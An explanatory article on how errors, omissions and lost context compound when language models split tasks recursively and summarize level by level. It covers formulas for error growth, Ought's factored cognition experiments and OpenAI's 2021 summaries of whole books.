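# Error and lost context in recursive decomposition and summarization by language models

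## What it means to split a task recursively

Recursive decomposition is a way to get a language model to do a task that is too large for it to do in one go. A system splits the task into subtasks, splits those again where needed, and then combines the answers level by level into an answer to the original task. Developers use the method to summarize whole books, answer questions about very long records and work through problems with many steps. A mistake in a small subtask can carry into the answers built on it, and the model works on each subtask without access to the rest. By simple arithmetic, the damage should grow with every level of splitting, but only experiments can show whether it does.

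### Calls and context windows

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each round of input and output is a call. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the software around it copies earlier text into the new input. The context window limits the size of a call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it in the documentation page *Context windows* as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself.

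Context windows are much larger than they were in 2021. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), used models that took 2,048 tokens, a few pages of a novel. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, based on Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

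Some inputs, such as a company's email archive, are still too big for one call. Even when the text fits, one call may not be enough for the task. Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the scoring range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, and GLM-4.7, running without its reasoning mode, lost 60.5%. Part of the average loss occurred because models with shorter context windows received the long inputs with the middle cut out.

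Other tasks go wrong because a single missed step can ruin the result. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates recall, where the answer is a fact somewhere in the text, from state tracking, where the model has to work out the answer by applying a long series of changes. In one state-tracking task, balls sit under cups and the text is a log of swaps; in two others, the model follows piles of coins or the open orders on a market. At 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models were close to perfect on recall, but on these three tasks they often did no better than naive strategies such as guessing. The tasks require little memory at any one moment, and a patient person could do them without error. The researchers told the models not to solve the tasks with code, so the scores measure what a call can do unaided.

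A log of swaps is easy to split. One call could process the first thousand swaps and pass the positions of the balls to the next call. But every later call then depends on those positions being right.

### A question with two levels of sub-questions

Wu and colleagues illustrate the general procedure with a request for a research report on climate change interventions. A model needs two operations to handle it. It can decompose the task by asking for answers to simpler tasks, or it can respond by answering the task directly, using any answers to simpler tasks.

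The first call receives the request for the report, which is too broad to answer well, and outputs a simpler request to list the most promising interventions. That is still too broad, so a second call splits it into narrower questions, including how effective it is to reduce food waste and how nations can coordinate when each would gain by leaving the effort to others. Two further calls answer these questions directly. Another call then uses the two answers to write the list, and a last call uses the list to write the report. A real system would generate more questions at each level, but the pattern would be the same. The call that writes the report receives only a line or two about food waste, which another call wrote from an earlier call's answer, and never receives the documents on the subject.

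The tasks form a tree, with the original request as its root. The two narrow questions are leaf tasks because a call does them directly on the original text or problem. Writing the list and writing the report are composition steps because each produces an answer from the answers to subtasks. A sub-answer is any answer that goes up the tree as input to a composition step.

A task's place in the tree can be described by its height or its depth. Height is the number of levels from the task down to the furthest leaf below it, so leaves have height 0, the list has height 1 and the report has height 2. Depth is the number of levels from the root down to the task, so the report has depth 0, the list has depth 1 and the narrow questions have depth 2. In lopsided trees, tasks at the same height can have different depths. If the report also needed a definition of "intervention" that one call could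 look up, that leaf would sit directly under the root, with height 0 like the narrow questions but depth 1. "Tree depth" is the number of levels below the root in the whole tree. The climate tree has tree depth 2, and a task done in a single call has tree depth 0.

A fixed rule can split some tasks. To summarize a book, for example, a program can cut the text into chunks of a set length, and the model only has to write the summaries. Splitting an open research question takes judgment, and a bad split can spoil the result even if every leaf answer is right.

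### False statements, omissions and lost context

A false statement is one that the source contradicts or does not support, such as when a document gives food waste as 8% of emissions and the leaf call returns 30%. An omission is a fact left out of an answer, such as when the sub-answer gives the 8% correctly but doesn't mention that the figure holds only for rich countries. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission counts as an error only if a later step needed the fact.

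Lost context is information in the source that a step needed but did not receive. Suppose page 2 of the document has a note that the figures exclude losses on farms, but the leaf call receives only pages 40 to 60. The call can copy every number correctly and still give a misleading answer.

Comparing a call's output with its own input will reveal false statements and omissions, but not lost context, because in that case the input itself lacks the needed information. A detail that a leaf call omits becomes lost context for every step above it, and a step that lacks context will often produce a false statement.

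### Supervising work that no one can check whole

Much of the early interest in such trees came from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers often train a model on human demonstrations or on human judgments of its output, which works only where a human can tell good output from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system. It proposes iterated amplification, which gives a human expert several copies of the current model as assistants. To compare two transit designs, the expert might ask one copy about usefulness, another about cost and another about risks, and then weigh the answers. Developers train the model to imitate the team's answers. The improved model supplies better assistants for the next round, and after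 many rounds it should approximate the output of an enormous tree of people, without anyone having to run that tree. The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. The method worked in trials on five small algorithmic tasks, with a program standing in for the human. However, the team was slightly less accurate on questions one level up than the model was on the level below, because each right answer needed several right sub-answers.

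HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal version of recursive splitting. Christiano described it in 2016 as a person answering questions with the help of a machine that answers just as that person would if they had the same machine, so the chain of consultation never ends. Ought's *Factored Cognition* project page describes a finite version, in which a person has fifteen minutes for a question but can delegate to 100 copies of themselves, each of whom also has fifteen minutes and can delegate to 100 more. Two levels of delegation involve 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, more than a working year, though nobody spends over fifteen minutes. The appeal for alignment is that people can read every message between the parts and judge any one step without understanding the whole. But if answers deteriorate on their way up the tree, so does the supervision that depends on them,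 and developers would be training a model on errors that no one could see.

### Ought's experiments with people

Both proposals depend on the factored cognition hypothesis. In its loose form, it holds that people or machines can solve complex intellectual tasks by splitting them recursively into small, self-contained subtasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the larger problem. In 2021, Wu and colleagues still described the extent to which natural tasks allow this as an open question. An exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook is a hard case because a student who reaches it has spent weeks learning the concepts it requires, and it is not clear how a crowd of workers who each spend fifteen minutes could substitute for that learning.

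Ought first tested the idea on people, before language models were good enough to replace them. From September to November 2018, it ran a relay game with programming puzzles that would take one player 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new to the puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in ten minutes. Some players received ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading. Players made progress more easily when the previous player had left a clear next step that made sense without the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

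Four solved puzzles out of 40 are limited evidence, because most of the players were new to the game, many puzzles got only a few turns, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. A relay is also a chain, without the parallel branches of a tree.

The later experiment did use trees. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes to rebut it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

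Ought tested each argument in three versions. The judges saw, at tree depth 0, only the claim; at depth 1, the claim with quotes; and at depth 2, the claim with subclaims that had their own quotes.

| Tree depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Accuracy goes up with depth here, but these figures are weak evidence. Ought chose the rule for pooling the judges' estimates after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Under other rules, accuracy at tree depth 2 fell as low as 55%, no better than judging the bare claim. Some judges at tree depth 2 also had more text to go on than those at tree depth 1, and the experts had instructions to write claims that suited two levels. Ought drew no conclusion about whether one level or two worked better. The clear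 finding was that judges looking at the same step gave widely different estimates, even though the arguments had only one to five steps.

The individual failures are more useful than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers, but the review mentions elsewhere that one of them is a college graduate. Ought described the general pattern using a claim S, a quote q and the full text t, where P(S | q) is above 0.6 but P(S | q, t) is below 0.1. A judge who reasons correctly from the quote will still get the answer wrong because the necessary context is lost. The same problem hurt true claims when the evidence was the tone of a whole paragraph, which no short quote could convey.

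Other failures happened in the composition step. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the judges missed that nothing connected the two. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. Under one pooling rule, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

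Ought's project page lists no later experiment with people. Its next dated entries, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for combining language-model calls.

Experiments with models can use far more steps and far deeper trees, but as with the film reviews, it is hard to choose what to compare the result with. Ought's judges at tree depth 0 saw no part of the review, so doing better than them shows only that quotes carry some information. The natural comparison was with a person who reads the whole review, but Ought had already used that person's verdict as the truth. For a model, the comparison might be with a single call on the full input, a shallower tree, or one running summary that the model revises from beginning to end. Deeper trees also tend to go with longer inputs and harder questions, so a deeper tree may give a worse answer because the task is harder. Experiments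 therefore have to test whether the final answer gets worse as a system adds levels, and specify what they are comparing it with.

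## Formulas that predict how error grows with depth

A compounding model is a formula that calculates the error of the final answer from the error rates of the individual steps. Four such models cover most arguments about recursive decomposition, but they give very different predictions for the same tree. They differ in what counts as success and in whether a later step can correct a mistake. Two specialized formulas, one for voting and one that divides the loss on very long inputs into three parts, appear later with the relevant experiments.

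The examples for all four formulas use the same tree, in which a system condenses a long report by hierarchical merging. The system summarizes chunks of the text separately, then summarizes groups of those summaries until one remains. A program cuts the text into 200 chunks, and a leaf call summarizes each. Twenty composition steps merge ten summaries each, three more merge six or seven each, and a last one merges the final three. The tree has 224 nodes on four levels, so its depth is 3. The error rates in the examples are illustrations, not measurements of any model.

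### Every step must be right

The simplest model counts the final answer as right only if every node is right. If each of N nodes is right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is right with probability pᴺ. At 99% accuracy per node, all 224 nodes are right about 10.5% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require a per-node accuracy of about 99.95%, or about one error in 2,100 nodes.

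The number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. If every composition step merges ten sub-answers, a tree of depth 1 has 11 nodes, a tree of depth 2 has 111 and a tree of depth 3 has 1,111. Most of those nodes are leaves. In the 224-node tree, all 200 leaves are correct 13.4% of the time, and the 24 composition steps lower that to 10.5%. Under this formula, a deep tree is inaccurate mainly because it covers a lot of text. Adding levels over the same 200 chunks also lowers accuracy, to 1.8% if the summaries are merged in pairs, which would take 199 composition steps on eight levels.

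Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this result in *Faith and Fate* for tasks in which a model applies the same function n times in parallel and a perfect final step combines the outputs. If each application fails independently with probability ε, the chance of a right answer is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ plus a small term for cases where wrong outputs still combine into the right answer. The proof requires the final step to have a low collision rate, meaning that different inputs almost never lead to the same output. Long multiplication meets this condition because a change in one partial product almost always changes the sum.

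Many composition steps do not meet this condition. If the question is whether a novel contains a murder, the leaf for chapter 3 can miss one and the final answer can still be correct, as long as the leaf for chapter 9 finds another. The same is true of summarization, since many different sets of chunk summaries would support an acceptable summary of the whole.

The chance that the whole tree is right also depends heavily on whether errors are independent. With 99% accuracy at each of 224 nodes, a run averages 2.24 errors whether or not they are independent. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, perhaps because an ambiguous instruction misleads every call at once, the tree is entirely right 99% of the time. If they are spread out so that every run has two or three, it is never entirely right. The same per-node accuracy therefore allows anything from 0% to 99%, and independent errors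 give 10.5%.

### One fact must survive the path to the root

A reader may care more about whether one important fact from the text reaches the final summary than about whether every node is right. That fact passes through only one node on each level. If each of those nodes keeps it with probability r, it survives L levels with probability rᴸ. For r = 0.9 and four levels, that is about 66%.

The two formulas give very different results because one gives the chance that a single fact reaches the root, while the other gives the chance that the whole tree is right. If each node succeeds 99% of the time, those chances are 96% and 10.5%.

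The path also lengthens slowly. When each composition step merges ten sub-answers, making the text ten times longer adds only one level. The survival rate of 66% for 200 chunks would fall to 59% for 2,000 and 53% for 20,000. The loss is never more than L × (1 − r), so it grows at most logarithmically with the text's length.

Incremental updating, in which a model reads a text chunk by chunk and revises one running summary, can pass a fact through many more calls than hierarchical merging does. A fact from the first of 200 chunks has to be kept in every later revision. Even if each call keeps it 99% of the time, it reaches the final summary only 13% of the time, against 96% in the merging tree. A fact from the last chunk passes through a single call, so the final summary should retain more from the end of the text.

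Whether the losses are independent matters less here. If the keep rate is 90% at each of four levels, the survival rate must be between 60% and 90%, however the losses depend on each other.

The formula is weak because it assumes that one r fits every fact at every level. Suppose each summary has room for 20 facts. The 200 leaf summaries then hold 4,000 facts and the final summary holds 20, so only 0.5% of the facts survive, no matter how good the model is. A rate like 0.9 can only describe facts so important that every summary on the path should keep them. A leaf call often can't identify those facts from its own chunk. If a minor character in chunk 12 turns out to be the killer in chunk 190, there is little in chunk 12 to show that the character belongs in its summary.

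### When splitting beats solving directly

Neither formula includes the risk of a bad split or compares the tree with a single call. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, do both. In their method, a model does the splitting as well as the solving and merging. The probability of success is

D × M × A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

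Here D is the probability that the model splits the problem correctly, M is the probability that it merges the solutions correctly, and each A is the accuracy on one of the n sub-problems. For a leaf, A is the accuracy of solving it directly. If the model splits a sub-problem again, its A comes from applying the same formula one level down.

A program does the splitting in the 224-node tree, so D is 1. If every leaf and merge has a 99% chance of being correct, the recursion gives the same 10.5% as before. If a model also had to plan the 24 splits, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, the figure would fall to 8.3%.

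Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues derive two requirements for splitting to be worthwhile. The product above must be larger than S, the accuracy of one direct attempt at the whole problem.

The first requirement is that D × M must be larger than S, meaning that splitting and merging must together be easier than solving the problem directly. Every A is a probability, so it is at most 1, and multiplying D × M by the A's can't make it larger. If D × M is no larger than S, the full product isn't either, and splitting can't do better than solving directly.

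The second requirement is that every leaf must be easier than the original problem. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so a single leaf with an accuracy of S or less rules out a gain. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues state this requirement too strongly, applying it to a direct attempt at every sub-problem, including those that the system will split further. Suppose one call always fails to sort 1,000 names or 500 names but always succeeds with 250. A direct attempt does no better on the halves than on the whole, yet a system that split twice and merged perfectly would always succeed.

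Meeting both requirements does not guarantee that splitting helps. If every leaf and merge is right 99% of the time, the requirements hold whenever S is below 99%, but splitting improves accuracy only when S is below 10.5%. S can fall that low because direct attempts also get worse as tasks grow. If a single call had to handle the same 200 chunks and got each one right 98% of the time, S would be only 1.8%, and the tree would be the better choice. Deciding whether to split therefore requires an estimate of S as well as the tree's compounded accuracy.

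Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues expect solving a problem directly to work better when the problem is small, and splitting it to work better above some size, the transition point. They found such points in their letter-list experiments, covered later.

The recursion also assumes that any wrong sub-answer makes the parent answer wrong, but their own system's merging prompt allows the model to fix mistakes it finds in the sub-answers. As they point out, merging then becomes another attempt at the parent problem with extra context, and it can succeed even when the sub-answers are wrong.

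### Composition steps that repair errors

The fourth model allows for such repairs. It follows one item, such as a claim in a summary, up the tree. A correct item stays correct at the next level with probability r, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability s. If a is the accuracy at one level, the accuracy at the next is

r × a + s × (1 − a)

Accuracy stops changing when ra + s(1 − a) equals a, so the limit is a = s/(1 − r + s). With r at 0.95 and s at 0.3, the limit is 0.3/0.35, or about 86%. Each level multiplies the gap between the current accuracy and this limit by r − s, which is 0.65 in this example.

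Accuracy approaches the same limit whatever its starting value. If 99% of leaf items are right, accuracy falls to 94%, 91% and 89% over the three levels of composition steps in the 224-node tree. If only 60% are right, it rises to 69%, 75% and 79%. Extra levels can improve an answer when leaf accuracy is low.

When s is 0, the formula again describes an item that has to survive every step. Setting s to 0 makes little difference in a shallow tree, where the 99% would fall to 85% instead of 89% after three levels. After 20 levels, it would fall to 35% instead of 86%.

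The formulas' predictions diverge quickly as trees get deeper. This table uses full trees in which every composition step merges ten sub-answers, and the last column starts from leaves that are 99% accurate.

| Tree depth | Nodes | Every node right (p = 0.99) | One fact survives (r = 0.9) | One item right, with repair (r = 0.95, s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 90% | 81% | 94% |
| 2 | 111 | 33% | 73% | 91% |
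| 3 | 1,111 | 0.001% | 66% | 89% |
| 4 | 11,111 | Practically 0% | 59% | 88% |

Experiments on self-correction, in which a model answers a question and then revises its answer over several rounds, give some support to the repair formula. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defined the two rates as the confidence level, which is the chance that a right answer stays right, and the critique score, which is the chance that a wrong one becomes right. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict the next rounds. Their predictions closely matched the results over five rounds in tests of eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy always converged to the same level.

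When Llama 3 8B was asked "Are you sure?", it gave up so many right answers to math problems that the limit was below its starting accuracy, and each round of revision lowered accuracy. With a perfect checker that protected every right answer, r was 1 and accuracy rose toward 100%.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo et al., 2025) uses a related formula for a chain of reasoning steps. It tracks the distance between the model's current estimate and the correct answer, rather than whether each answer is right or wrong. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − γα and adds random noise. Here α measures how well the step's question targets the remaining error, and γ is how much weight the model gives the new evidence. The error shrinks if the question is well aimed, stays the same if it is irrelevant and grows if it is misleading.

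Jin and colleagues conclude that the expected error first falls and then rises as steps are added, so there is a best number of steps. Their formula produces this pattern only if later steps are worse than earlier ones or carry too much weight. If the weights, the noise and the quality of the questions stay the same, the expected error moves in only one direction.

### Why summaries cannot restore an omission

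In the self-correction tests, the model had the full question in every round, whereas a composition step has only the sub-answers, which limits the errors it can correct.

Suppose two reports are identical except that one notes that its figure of 8% for food waste covers only rich countries. If the leaf summary omits the note, both reports can produce the same summary. Every later step then has the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for restoring the note for one report and not the other. The general version of this is the data-processing inequality from information theory, under which processing a message cannot add information about its source.

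The one exception is that the model might supply the missing note if its training data included the report or articles about it. It might also supply a note that is usual in such reports but absent from this one, replacing the omission with a false statement.

False statements are easier to repair than omissions because sub-answers often overlap. If one leaf gives the figure as 30% and two others give 8%, a composition step can reject the 30%. So s can be well above 0 for false statements, but it is 0 for a fact that every summary omits, unless the model can supply it from another source. As levels are added, false statements can level off while omissions keep accumulating. The top summary of a very deep tree could therefore be fairly accurate but lack most of the important information. Letting composition steps reread the source text remedies this.

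### The compounding argument and its critics

The argument that errors must overwhelm long tasks draws heavily on work by Dziri and colleagues. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and represented each solution as a graph whose nodes are small computations. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right without worked examples. In the written-out solutions, nearly all nodes near the inputs were fully correct, but this share fell sharply toward zero farther from the inputs. Nodes that correctly processed a wrong input were usually more common than nodes that introduced a new mistake.

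They also prove a result for a function that a model applies repeatedly to its own output. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and recovers from a wrong input with probability at most c, accuracy tends to at most c/(c + ε). This is the repair formula, with ε in place of 1 − r and c in place of s. They assume that c is much smaller than ε, because in exact arithmetic a wrong input leads to the right output only by chance. This assumption makes their conclusion pessimistic. Much of the dispute about compounding is about the size of c. With ε at 0.05, accuracy settles near 2% if c is 0.001 and near 86% if c is 0.3.

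In Dziri and colleagues' own data, a wrong step did not always lead to a wrong answer. For four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3% of the correct final answers came from solutions with at least one error. They attribute such cases to memorized answers, which gives little reason to expect the same in new problems.

LeCun (2024), a computer scientist at New York University and then also at Meta, applied the argument to single tokens in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, and cited Dziri and colleagues. He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He called this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The slides at a later seminar included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed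 at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Miranda proposes testing whether this formula or a version with recovery better fits the output of a model that works with an automatic proof checker. The post has no results yet.

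The assumption that errors are permanent drew objections early. In a discussion of the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then correct it, so the chance of a wrong final answer rises and then falls. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a more recent defense of compounding, assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens can't undo an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable if the whole output has to match word for word, but not if only the final answer counts.

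Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors are neither uniform nor independent. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, depend on distant context and carry most of the risk. A mistake in one of these key tokens makes the following text consistent with the mistake, so errors come in clusters. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, the chance that it is correct is roughly

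(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest, and e_non falls toward zero as context builds up. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability declines only as a power of the length. If k grows with the square root of n, the decline is faster but still slower than exponential. If k stops growing, so does the damage.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues only hypothesize this, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. If key tokens are instead a fixed 9% of the text, k grows in proportion to n, and the decline is still exponential, but slower. The idea does apply to trees, though. If an answer depends on only 20 of the 224 nodes, and each is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right 82% of the time.

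The evidence against a constant error rate is more direct. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary pairing common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of seven models that answered without reasoning first, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

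To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with right or wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because the context was longer. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. Errors in the history did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

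The same work also presents the compounding formula as a reason for optimism. If errors are independent and each step succeeds with the same probability p, a model can complete ln(q)/ln(p) steps with probability q. For a 50% chance of success, raising p from 99% to 99.9% extends the task from 69 steps to 693. In a version of the task with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Under the formula, GPT-5's result would mean one error in nearly 10,000 steps.

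For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context reduced the damage from past errors. Leaf calls in a tree start with no earlier turns, so a constant error rate is a more plausible assumption for them than for a long conversation. Composition steps are more vulnerable to past errors because their input consists of earlier outputs. If wrong sub-answers make further mistakes more likely, r and s will be lower in the parts of the tree where errors are already common.

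## OpenAI's summaries of whole books, 2021

The 224-node tree in those examples has realistic proportions. In 2021, Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, with about 200 leaf calls per book. They concluded that errors at the lower levels compound at each composition step and become large errors in the final summary. Their results fit that conclusion, but most of them also fit other explanations.

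OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presents the project mainly as a test of how people can supervise a model on tasks that take too long to check, such as summarizing a novel. Labelers, the people OpenAI paid to write and judge summaries, needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to write the summary. A single step of the tree took them less than a fiftieth of that time. The project used enough labeler time for about 100,000 sample summaries and judgments of single steps, or for at most 2,000 summaries of whole books.

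### From 600 tokens to a whole book

The system used hierarchical merging, and a program cut each book into chunks, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it could. For an average book, the tree looked like this:

| Height | Calls | Input to each call | Longest output allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | About 20 | 10 to 13 summaries | 192 tokens |
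| 2 | A few | Up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | The remaining summaries | 384 tokens |

Trees rarely reached height 4 or more. Every call was the same kind of task, so Wu and colleagues trained one model for all heights. They had found that separate models for heights 0 and 1 worked less well.

Each step was supposed to shorten its input by a factor of 5 to 10. *Romeo and Juliet*, one of the examples OpenAI published, is short enough for a tree of height 2. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the play's 25,433 words became 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven summaries totaling 692 words, and then a final summary of 116 words, or one word for every 219 in the play.

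A chunk from the middle of a novel is hard to follow on its own, so each call also received as many earlier summaries from the same depth of the tree as would fit, in order. With a chunk of 600 tokens and space for the new summary, a window of 2,048 tokens had room for only about ten full-length leaf summaries, which covered roughly the preceding 5% of an average book. At height 1, where the summaries to be merged took up most of the window, there was room for one to three. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying the preceding text itself instead of summaries, but the results were worse because so little of it fit.

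The earlier summaries gave each call some of the context it would otherwise have lost, but they also let errors spread from one leaf to another. If a leaf call names the wrong character, the mistake passes to the next leaf calls as well as up to the composition step. The leaves were therefore not independent and did not start with a clean history, which made the tree more like a long conversation than the simple formulas assume.

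### Training one step at a time

Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. In the first stage, labelers wrote summaries for single steps of the tree and the model learned to imitate them. In the second stage, the model wrote two summaries of the same input and a labeler picked the better one.

Training a summarizer on such choices takes two more steps, which OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes for short posts. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which summary a person will prefer and gives each summary a score. Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizer to write summaries that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Choosing between summaries is faster than writing them. On leaf tasks, the smaller model did clearly better when trained on 10,000 written summaries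 plus 10,000 choices than on 20,000 written summaries.

Two training decisions affect what the experiment can show about errors. The first was to treat each step as a separate task. If a leaf summary left out a detail that the final summary needed, the final summary might get a low score, but the leaf summary would not be penalized for it. The model therefore had no direct incentive to keep details for later steps.

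The other decision was to have labelers judge each summary only against the direct input to that call. They judged coverage, accuracy, coherence and, at greater heights, how well the summary described broad developments instead of listing events. At height 0 the input included a passage of the book, but at every other height it consisted of summaries. If a leaf summary said that a character had died when the character had only fainted, a labeler one level up would mark a summary that repeated the death as accurate and might mark down one that left it out. This saved time, because labelers above height 0 did not have to consult the book, but it also meant that training at heights 1 to 3 could reward a model for passing errors on.

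Wu and colleagues trained from the bottom of the tree up. The first rounds used only the leaves at the beginning of each book. The next rounds used the "first subtree", the first composition step and the 10 to 13 leaves below it. Later rounds used steps from the whole tree. Paying labelers to judge a merged summary made little sense while the summaries below it were still poor.

### Forty books from 2020

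For the main test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-review site Goodreads. GPT-3's training data predated them, so the model could not have memorized the plots. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary of it, and rated the other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

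The best model with 175 billion parameters scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on just over 15%. The average human-written summary scored about 6, according to OpenAI, and the model's average was well below that. Reinforcement learning made a large difference at this size. The model that had only imitated labelers sometimes repeated itself. Its summary of *Dear Edward*, a novel about the only survivor of a plane crash, repeats over and over that Edward is famous because he is the boy who was pulled from the wreckage.

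A summary could get a high score and still contain errors. The reinforcement-learning model's summary of the same novel got 6 out of 7 overall and for accuracy. In it, Edward receives a letter from a man called Mark, who says he has left Edward $7.3 million. But Mark was a passenger on the plane, and in the labeler's summary the money comes from Mark's brother. Because raters accepted some errors, the 5% figure can't be compared with the formula in which every node has to be right.

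The program that cut up the books chose the exact boundaries partly at random, and Wu and colleagues found that this alone significantly affected the summaries. A cut in the middle of a conversation can put a question in one leaf and its answer in the next.

The kind of book mattered as well. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and their summaries ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by average rating. Six books is a small sample, and they differed from the novels in many ways, but the ranking suggests that how much passages depend on each other may matter more than the number of levels. A chapter of history tends to explain who its people are and why they matter, while a scene in a novel usually relies on the reader to remember this from earlier in the book.

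### The mistakes that readers found

The most frequent and serious problem in the labelers' reports was confusion between characters. Summaries attributed one character's actions to another, got relationships wrong, and sometimes called the main character by the name of a minor character or even the author. Wu and colleagues blame pronouns and long dialogues, and think joining summaries probably made the problem worse.

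Such confusion was severe in some of the published examples. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. In one of the model's summaries, the crash kills Finn's best friend, Mo, but two paragraphs later Mo notices her mother standing alone at a wedding and sends someone over to ask her to dance. Labelers gave this summary 2 out of 7 overall and 1.5 for accuracy. The last composition step put the death and the wedding into one short text without fixing the obvious contradiction.

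In another example, the imitation-trained model's summary of *Big Summer* begins with Christina, who has a baby and moves to a summer cottage. It then gives Christina the job and friends of Daphne, the novel's main character, whom it never names. Earlier summaries may have caused this. If a chunk's narrator appears only as "I", the model would naturally use the most recent name in the context, and the next leaf would then receive that name as context.

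The summaries also failed to pick out what was important. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, *A Promised Land*, never mentioned that he had been president. Summaries of fantasy and science fiction often left out the rules of the invented world, without which the plot makes little sense. The summaries also tended to list events when a reader would have wanted one sentence about their overall significance. Wu and colleagues describe a harder version of this problem, in which love or resentment builds up through small details across a whole book. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme disappears at the first level of summarization even if each individual summary is good.

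Labelers also reported trouble with flashbacks and scene changes, and quotes that gave a false impression of a character. They noticed that the summaries gave more space to the early parts of a book. None of the formulas predicts this for a merging tree, where a fact from the last chapter passes through as many composition steps as one from the first.

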